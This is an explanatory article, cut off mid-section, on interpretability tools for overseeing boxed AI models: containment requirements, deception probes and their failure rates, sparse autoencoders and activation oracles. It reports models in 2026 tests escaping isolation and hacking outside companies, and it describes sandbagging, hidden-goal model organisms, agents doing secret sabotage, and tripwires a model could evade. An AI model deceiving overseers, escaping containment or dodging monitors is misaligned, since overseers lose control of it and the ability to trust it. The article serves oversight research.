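# Interpretability tools for containing a boxed AI model: reading activations, replaying runs and disabling weights

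## What a boxed model is and what its overseers can reach

A boxed AI model runs inside a container: the hardware, software and rules that limit what the model can receive, send and change. Its overseers, the people who control the container, might be a company's safety team testing a new model before release, or an outside institute doing the same. Because they control the machine, they can also read the numbers inside the model while it works, stop it in the middle of a sentence, run the same episode again and switch off parts of the model. Interpretability research tries to work out from those numbers what a neural network is computing and why. How much the overseers gain from their access depends largely on how good interpretability tools are.

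### How a language model produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates text by repeating this step.

A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, often many billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. The model computes the activations from the weights and the input, so they differ from prompt to prompt, and they disappear afterwards unless someone saves them.

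The computation starts with a lookup, in which each token receives a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through the model's layers one after another. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. If $h^{(\ell)}_t$ is the stream at token $t$ on arrival at layer $\ell$, then

$$h^{(\ell+1)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}_1, \dots, h^{(\ell)}_t\big)$$

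where $f_\ell$ stands for the layer's own work. Part of that work, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens; the rest processes each token's vector separately. Since layers add to the stream, anything an early layer puts there can remain available to later ones, and an observer who records the stream after layer 20 has the accumulated result of twenty layers. The volume is considerable. In a model with 100 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers, a single token produces a million numbers in the residual stream alone, and an answer of a thousand tokens produces a billion.

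After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature $T$, and a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. Suppose only three tokens are in contention, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It picks the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Computers generate these draws with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same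 draws.

### What outputs leave open

If a tester asks a boxed model a hard chemistry question and the model replies that it does not know, it may lack the knowledge or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its real ability on a test. Asking again only produces more text with the same ambiguity.

A tester who can read activations can find information that is lost before the last step and so never reaches the output. While the model writes its denial, the residual stream may carry the correct answer or some trace of the fact that this is a test.

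Because the model can be paused and replayed, the tester can save a snapshot (a copy of everything needed to continue) just before the denial and rerun the model from there as often as necessary. Each rerun can change one thing or add a measurement that nobody thought of the first time. This is not possible with human subjects, because a person who hears a question twice remembers the first time.

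Random sampling can also change a model's answer. If the tester deletes a line saying that this is an exam and the model now answers correctly, the cause may be the deletion or the sampling. Running both versions with the same seed helps to tell which.

Finally, the tester can disable weights by setting them to zero, which is called ablation. If zeroing a small group of weights changes the model's answer from "I don't know" to the correct one, the model already had the knowledge and something was suppressing it. Overseers can also use ablation directly for containment, by removing a dangerous skill before they let the model do any work.

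### The container as a laboratory

The idea of using a container for experiments is older than the transformer. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* argued for it in 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with roughly human ability at all kinds of tasks. The post imagines a government crash programme around 2040 that builds an AGI before anybody can guarantee its safety. It argues that the programme would spend several years working with machines that are impressive but still manageable, much as the first nuclear reactor came before the first bomb.

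According to the post, runaway self-improvement requires three things: the ability to change its own code, access to data and hardware, and enough intelligence to make changes that help. Overseers can restrict the first two directly, which gives them time for study while the machine lacks the third. The post suggests requiring human approval for any incoming data, freezing all computation if the source code changes too much too fast, setting traps for malevolent behaviour, and testing how well people can monitor and read the machine's thoughts.

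The comments on the post contain objections that still apply. A machine that knows it is in a box, and knows what its overseers hope to see, will look friendly whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour in the box is weak evidence of how it would behave outside. One reply was that a project could use each version only for experiments, never release it, and consider releasing only a successor substantially changed in light of the results. That helps, but the same question arises for the successor. Access to activations offers a more direct answer, at least in principle, because overseers could look for signs that the machine recognises the test. Other commenters doubted that developers with rivals would accept the slow, cautious programme the post describes, or that anyone could usefully freeze a program that keeps rewriting itself.

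### Six requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned the idea into a list of engineering requirements. It begins with the problem that developers learn whether an AGI is dangerous by testing it, and the test may itself be dangerous.

One illustration is an AGI whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. A thorough player explores everything the game permits, including bugs, and human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code on the console. The program could use such a bug to set its score to the largest number that the game's four-byte field holds, $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. Some testing software copies scores into a larger field before reporting them, so the program might get a still higher score by breaking into the computer that simulates the console. It would then have broken out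 of two restricted environments without any malice, collecting an enormously larger reward each time, and would be running on a server that may well have an internet connection.

Babcock and colleagues define a container as an addition or change to the software beneath an AGI that ensures the AGI cannot break the rules its developers rely on. Ideally, the AGI would be a series of pure, deterministic function calls, in which the same inputs always give the same outputs and nothing else changes. Each of the six requirements prevents some departure from that ideal. The paper uses Mario mainly to motivate the problem, but the example can illustrate all six requirements.

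The container should have no unintended channels. The Mario program was supposed to receive a picture of the screen and return button presses, but bugs also gave it access to the console's memory and, from there, the host computer. Cutting the internet connection is the obvious precaution. Babcock and colleagues also worry about radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything a program can store during one test and retrieve in the next.

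Logs and debugging data must be trustworthy. A debugger should show developers the actual computation, not what the AGI chooses to display. The Mario score is not trustworthy because the program under test can write to it. If the program could also write to the log of button presses, it could leave developers a fake record of brilliant, legitimate play.

Tripwires are reliable checks that run during the test and halt it if something looks wrong. One Mario tripwire might fire when the score rises faster than the rules allow, and another when the simulated console executes code that is not part of the game. The AGI should be unable to remove its tripwires. It should also be unable to inspect them in detail, because it can stay just below a threshold it has learned.

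Reproducibility means that developers can add instruments to an AGI, rerun it on the same inputs and get the same result. All randomness must come from an explicit seed, never from accidents such as which of two processes happens to finish first. Faced with an impossible Mario score, the developers could rerun the game from the same seed, record the console's memory at every frame, and find the exact button press at which playing turned into programming. (Large models run on parallel processors, where small rounding differences make this harder than it sounds.)

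The remaining two requirements protect experiments from one another. Secure reset returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test. Without it, a Mario program that had rewritten the server's firmware could affect whatever ran there next. Test isolation keeps experiments that run at the same time from influencing each other. If one copy of the program could pass a hint to another on the same machine, developers who saw both find the same bug would mistake one discovery for two independent ones.

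Only some of these requirements are about keeping the AGI contained. Trustworthy logs and reproducibility are included so that designers can learn from the test, and they are the closest earlier equivalents of reading activations and replaying runs. Babcock and colleagues also write that an air gap, which disconnects a computer from every network, removes some channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. They knew of no existing software that met all six requirements, and they proposed layering familiar protections, such as virtual machines, so that a flaw in one layer would not compromise the whole system. They also warned that graphics processors, now the usual hardware for large models, shared memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have.

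Developers will accept only so much burden from containment measures. The paper calls a measure light if it burdens them about as much as adopting a software library, and heavy if it severely hampers their work, for example by letting an AGI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Light measures seemed enough for the research of 2016. They would probably not be enough for systems that have shown they can improve themselves, and beyond some level of intelligence even log files would need careful handling.

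Jacob Cannell, an independent AI writer, extended the laboratory idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which proposes developing AGI inside sealed simulated worlds. The AGI's makers could inspect the agents and refine the design over many trials before any agent had contact with the real world.

### The dispute over white boxes

These proposals assume that overseers who look inside a machine can make sense of what they find. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, was optimistic about this. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and write every part of them, and can analyse and manipulate them "however we want at essentially no cost". She contrasted them with the brain, whose 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections scientists can measure only coarsely or a few at a time.

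Much of Belrose's argument depends on backpropagation, the main algorithm used in training. It computes the direction in which to adjust every weight to improve a developer's chosen measure of performance fastest, and training takes many small steps of this kind. Belrose held that backpropagation is almost impossible to trick, because everything the network computes enters the calculation. A secret plan that contributes nothing to the score would tend to disappear, since training favours the simplest solution that performs well.

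Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepted that this access exists but disputed its value. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) responds to a later essay that Belrose wrote with Quintin Pope. Byrnes agreed that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. But a satisfying explanation of why the model reliably outputs "apple" and not "banana" after a certain prompt might take decades of work. By contrast, aeroplane designers can probably explain fairly soon why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, and the maintainers of an ordinary computer program can often explain its odd behaviour within minutes. A trained network is closer to an enormous program that nobody wrote or documented. Byrnes thought the terms "white box" and "black box" had become useless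 and asked both camps to drop them.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another response to the same essay, similarly argues that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines it. In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose maintained that her case needs only some form of white-box optimisation. She added that even developers limited to writing prompts would be better placed than people dealing with other people, because such developers can run many controlled experiments.

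The two sides were partly talking about different things. Belrose was mostly defending the claim that developers can easily change a network, while Byrnes was denying that they can easily explain one. An overseer can save a snapshot, replay a run or fix a seed without a theory of what the network is doing. Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to reading activations and disabling weights, which require such a theory, or at least a reliable way to find the numbers that matter among billions that do not.

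Pope and Belrose had written that developers can reset an AI's memories after each trial, which makes the trials perfectly reproducible. Byrnes accepted this for language models, which do not alter their weights as they think, but he also doubted that it would hold for a system that learned continuously, as brains do. Such a system would change slightly whenever it read something new, so results from the day before might no longer apply. This is a modern version of the 2014 worry about self-rewriting programs. A snapshot that included the weights would still permit an exact reset, but it would restore the earlier system, and the overseers would need some other reason to think that the current one behaves the same way.

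### Isolation in practice

In 2026 four leading developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security evaluations in July in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents of its own, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Meta announced a case in August, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* traces the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors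 that left internet access open, whereas in OpenAI's case the model itself overcame the isolation. Isolation alone has therefore failed because of both human error and model abilities. Records held useful evidence at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI's technical report lists several signs of trouble before the breach that the company missed or did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

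## Checking activations for a chosen concept

Overseers of a boxed model usually know some of what they want to detect, such as the model lying in its answers or somebody asking it for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tests activations for one chosen concept, can alert them while the model is still running. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

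### Fitting a linear probe

To check activations for a concept such as deception, developers first need pairs of texts that differ in deceptiveness and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such pairs from 306 true facts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each fact appeared twice as the assistant's answer, once after a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) describing an honest assistant and once after a prompt describing a deceptive one. The researchers also cut the last five words of each fact, so that an answer such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" could still end truthfully or falsely. Since the two answers match word for word, any difference between their activations has to come from the prompt.

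The developers then run each text through the model and record the residual stream at one layer. They keep only the activations for the answer's tokens, because the instructions contain the word "deceptive" and a probe given the instruction tokens could succeed just by detecting that word.

From these recordings the developers fit a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$. The simplest method takes the average activation of each group and subtracts one from the other:

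$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

Logistic regression, a common alternative, starts with an arbitrary $w$ and $b$ and adjusts both until the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. With either method, the probe scores a new activation $h$ by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in $w$, adding the products together, and then adding $b$:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

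If $w$ is $(2, -1)$ and $b$ is $-1$, an activation of $(3, 1)$ scores $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$ and sets off the alarm, while $(1, 2)$ scores $2 - 2 - 1 = -1$ and does not. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries.

Developers often adjust the threshold after fitting the probe. They score ordinary honest responses and set the threshold so that, for example, only 1% of them trigger an alarm. The probe then has a 1% false-alarm rate on that kind of response, and its recall is the share of deceptive responses it catches. Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so developers cannot use it to work out how many alarms to expect.

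### Layers, tokens and the case for simplicity

How easily a concept can be read can depend on the layer. Early layers mostly carry information about the words themselves, and the last layers are specialised for choosing the next token, so developers tend to look in the middle. They usually fit a probe at several layers and keep the probe that does best on examples not used for fitting.

The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the facts, the tokens and the pair of prompts. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%, although the comparison covered three layers. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. Developers therefore have more to gain from thinking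 about what "honest" and "deceptive" mean in their examples than from searching for the best layer.

A probe produces a score for each token, but overseers want one score for the whole response. They can take the last token's score, average the scores of all the tokens, or train the probe to give some tokens more weight. They can also add a question at the end. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and probed the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

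A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the model must already have put the concept into a form that is easy to read. A larger network attached to the same activations could compute part of the result itself. For example, given the activations for two numbers being multiplied, a powerful enough probe could learn to multiply them, and its success would not show that the model had worked out the answer. Powerful probes can also more easily memorise quirks in a few hundred training examples.

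These arguments for simplicity are weaker when overseers have plenty of data and want only a good alarm. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). Their most powerful probe was a small transformer that used activations from many tokens and six layers at once. On the larger models, its AUROC was usually within 0.05 of the simpler probes'. The exception was Kimi K3, a large open model, on which it reached 0.98 while an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89.

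### Probes for strategic deception

The paired-prompt design comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in February 2025, describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The training prompts asked the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. This material was very simple, but the tests included a scenario in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. According to Natarajan and colleagues, AUROC on such tests was above 0.96.

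Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe judged each response by its average token score, but the code set the threshold using pooled individual token scores from the calibration responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe's detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

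In other tests, probes detected a narrower range of deception than the first results suggested. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on the original prompts and tested it on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew. Training on prompts written for that kind of pressure raised the score on that dataset to 0.697. Choosing the best type of prompt for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although the researchers chose after seeing the results. Overseers could probably benefit from tailored prompts if they know which kind of lie they fear, but they cannot count on the same gain if they want one detector for every kind.

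These probes also tend to flag fiction and role play as deception, perhaps because they partly detect whether writing is factual or invented. Unfamiliar writing styles cause similar errors, but Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that this was largely due to the training data. After he added more varied styles, average AUROC on styles not in the training data was between 0.979 and 0.983.

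It is harder to know whether these probes would catch a model that had acquired a secret during training. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues built 13 that reasoned about a hidden belief or habit but denied it when asked. One always assumed that the user was a woman, then claimed not to know the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe that used a follow-up question fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, held up better at 0.75 for both probes, so some of the loss probably came from thresholds that no longer suited the model. Another language model that could read the organisms' written reasoning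 reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

The FAR.AI probes did much better on organisms of this kind, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues examined. However, reading activations on this test offered little beyond what a careful question could reveal. A simple baseline, which used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked about its honesty, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe.

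One of the eight organisms had learned to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of those to free users, with whom the organism behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal while acting in its normal role. If so, an inspection before release could miss a goal that becomes active only under conditions the overseers did not reproduce.

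Their results were stronger for AI agents carrying out tasks. They gave the agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each action they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. On one collection of these tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions as text. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, one of the probes caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did. The text monitors were not given the agents' reasoning, which would have helped them, and the researchers set the thresholds on the same runs they used for testing. Even so, the tasks were long and realistic, and the results are a large improvement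 on those of the early deception probes.

All of these figures depend on correctly labelled examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers have very few reliable examples of strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may be acting by reflex. A probe could score perfectly on both kinds of example and still fail to detect a model that was lying to protect a plan.

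Censored models provide a more natural test. Some Chinese models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes trained on unrelated material could detect the false answers. Asking the same model to judge its own answer worked about equally well but took more compute.

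### Very long inputs in Gemini

Google has put probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and studied users' inputs, not the model's outputs. The main problem was detecting a short dangerous passage in a very long text, which would also be a problem for anyone monitoring a boxed agent over a long task.

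Averaging hides such a passage. If ten consecutive tokens in a 100,000-token text score 5 and the rest score $-1$, the average is $-0.9994$, almost exactly what a harmless text would get. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks hidden in long inputs. A more elaborate probe with learned token weights missed 88%.

Taking the highest score makes the passage easy to find, but the longer a text is, the more likely the probe is to raise a false alarm somewhere in it. One version that used the highest score missed only 0.4% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless inputs. Another raised false alarms on 82% of those inputs.

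The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It averages the scores within a window of ten tokens, moves the window along the text, and keeps the highest result:

$$S = \max_t \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j$$

The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token within a window. The ten suspicious tokens in the example now score 5, while a single stray token with a score of 5 gives only $-0.4$, because its nine neighbours pull the average down. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless inputs, although its training texts were all short. Training directly on long texts gave similar results but took 22 times the resources.

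To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues combined the different kinds of error into one weighted rate. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless. The selected probe's rate was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the averaging linear probe. A variant of the new probe reached 2.50%, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%), although Kramár and colleagues claim at one point that it outperforms every language model in the comparison. The probe's real advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. However, it missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, roughly twice as many as Flash did.

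### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a boxed model produces 100,000 responses and 10 of them are deceptive. The overseers have an excellent probe, with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, they can expect the following:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Honest | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

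The probe raises about 1,010 alarms, and about 10 of them are right. Honest responses are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber nearly all of the deceptive ones. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $q$ the share of responses that are deceptive, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{rq}{rq + f(1-q)}$$

which comes to just under 1% here. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%.

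An automatic tripwire that shut the model down at every alarm would therefore be wrong about 99 times in 100. The probe is still useful because it narrows 100,000 responses to about 1,000 while missing few of the deceptive ones. At five minutes per response, a human reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to check every response, but only about 84 to check the alarms.

The second check then has to find 10 deceptive responses among 1,000 honest ones that look suspicious. If it had 99% recall and 1% false alarms on this group, about 20 responses would remain, half of them deceptive. Those figures are hard to reach because the first probe has already removed the easy cases. If both checks mistake fiction for lying, the second will confirm most of the first probe's false alarms. It needs to use different evidence, such as the agent's files, a search for the facts, or a replay of the run from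 just before the alarm.

The second check cannot catch anything the probe has missed. At the corrected recall of 73.2% from the Apollo replication, two or three of the ten deceptive responses would never reach it. Overseers can lower the probe's threshold to catch more, but then they have to run more second checks.

Google's researchers tested a probe with two thresholds. It dismisses inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error overlapped. For deception as rare as in the example, overseers would probably want to check the high-scoring inputs as well.

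False alarms are a bigger problem with agents that work through long tasks, because a monitor may score every step. If each honest step has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, an honest run of 200 steps has an 87% chance of causing at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a high AUROC but warn that false positives may still be a problem in real use.

### Sparse autoencoders

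A probe can find only what its makers thought to look for. Overseers of an unfamiliar model might prefer to see a list of whatever concepts are active and notice anything strange. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to produce that list. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned list. (Activation verbalizers, which describe activations in words, are a more recent attempt at the same thing.)

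The first part of the network, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$, perhaps 50,000 features for an activation of 4,000 numbers. Each feature has a direction in the decoder. The rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

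Training minimises two quantities together:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, which makes the network describe each activation with as few features as possible. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. If $\lambda$ is too high, the description is short but leaves out much of the activation. The penalty also weakens the features that should be active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this side effect by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strengths (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

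Nobody supplies labels during training. Afterwards, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They might name a feature that responds to insincere compliments "flattery", even if nobody had planned to look for flattery. The name is a guess from examples, and the feature may respond to other things as well.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported testing ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which the team found needed little compute and worked very well. If the autoencoders had isolated the model's real concepts, the classifiers built on them should have handled the unfamiliar prompts well. Partly because of this result, the team decided to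 give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also match them at finding misleading patterns in the data. The paper also lists earlier successes, including other researchers' use of features to find and remove bias in a classifier.

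The poor results may arise partly because a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without reference to the task, whereas a linear probe uses labelled examples to search for the most useful direction. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and the part it loses may contain information that the overseers need. Some of the problem may also lie in the features it learns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew all the true features, and it recovered only 9% of them.

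The labels present a further risk for containment. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that adjusting features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. An overseer who watched only those features could have been falsely reassured. These failures mostly concern detecting a concept chosen beforehand, which is what probes are for. They leave open whether sparse autoencoders can help overseers find something they had not thought of, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says more ambitious versions may still be worth pursuing. The post recommends judging them on useful tasks against strong alternatives.

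### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Even a probe that is nearly always right may be reading something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose that two numbers in a model's residual stream increase when it is about to lie. Later layers use the first to choose a false answer, but no later layer uses the second. A probe could predict every lie by reading the second number, but setting that number to zero would not prevent any of them.

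Because of noise, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the first number in an activation is the strength of a concept plus some unrelated noise, and the second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the most accurate reading of the concept, which corresponds to the direction $(1, -1)$. But adding this direction to the activations to strengthen the concept would also alter the second number, disturbing whatever the noise represents. The difference between the group averages would give $(1, 0)$, which detects the concept less accurately because it leaves the noise in, but can change the concept without altering the second number.

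Bajwa and Poesio looked for this gap between reading and changing in a real model, using directions for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). They tested each direction as a detector and then for steering, which means adding it to the activations during a run. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression found better detectors, while the difference of averages gave better steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, apparently in part because of the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. These results come from a single small model and may not hold elsewhere, but they show that overseers have to test the two uses separately.

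The gap matters less when a probe is used only as an alarm. Overseers can rely on a by-product as long as it still accompanies the behaviour, but they cannot assume that it will do so in a new setting, in a later version of the model, or in a model that can influence its own activations. Before they describe a probe's score as the model's belief, or remove the probe's direction to try to remove a behaviour, they need to change the activations and see what happens. Bajwa and Poesio found that even this test can give conflicting answers, because pushing the activations along a direction may change how the model judges a situation without changing what it does, or the reverse.

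## Translating activations into words

An overseer puzzled by a transcript may not know which concept to probe for or how to interpret a sparse autoencoder's list of features. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". But a language model can write a plausible description that isn't based on the activations, so the overseer needs some reason to think that this one is.

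### Activation oracles

Activations are vectors, just as tokens are once they enter a transformer, so researchers can feed one model's activations to another alongside ordinary text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations supplied in this way. For three activations recorded at layer 18, the oracle's prompt contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder:

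$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If $h$ has a length of 10 and $v$ a length of 250, the software shrinks $v$ to a length of 10 before adding it. The direction of $v$ stays the same, and the oracle can take activations from different layers without recalibration.

Training the oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. They can give the studied model a hidden instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", then record its activations during a conversation and ask the oracle about the assistant's tone. They can also ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true. In a third task, they train the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones, using examples that can come from any text. The oracle receives the activations but not the text, and training adjusts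 its weights to make the correct answer more likely. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, and training took only 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the secret word with 21% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a Llama model that followed hidden encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that use only the model's text, such as having the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is".

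An oracle that can reconstruct the original text from the activations could answer many questions correctly without finding anything that is not already in the transcript. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and recorded activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for open models correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14% of the time, against 5% for a model without oracle training, so they recovered some information that was not in the prompt. But the fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so if a model answers questions, an overseer would do better to question it directly.

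Training material matters a good deal. The oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of example in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found problems with both the hidden-instruction conversations and the token-prediction task, and warns that text reconstruction still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It recommends using better conversations, text written by the studied model, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. However, it predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels.

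### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Researchers can label a hidden instruction because they wrote it. They cannot label what a model has worked out for itself and not mentioned, which is often what overseers want to know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got round this by making the activation its own answer key. Their system, developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

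$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

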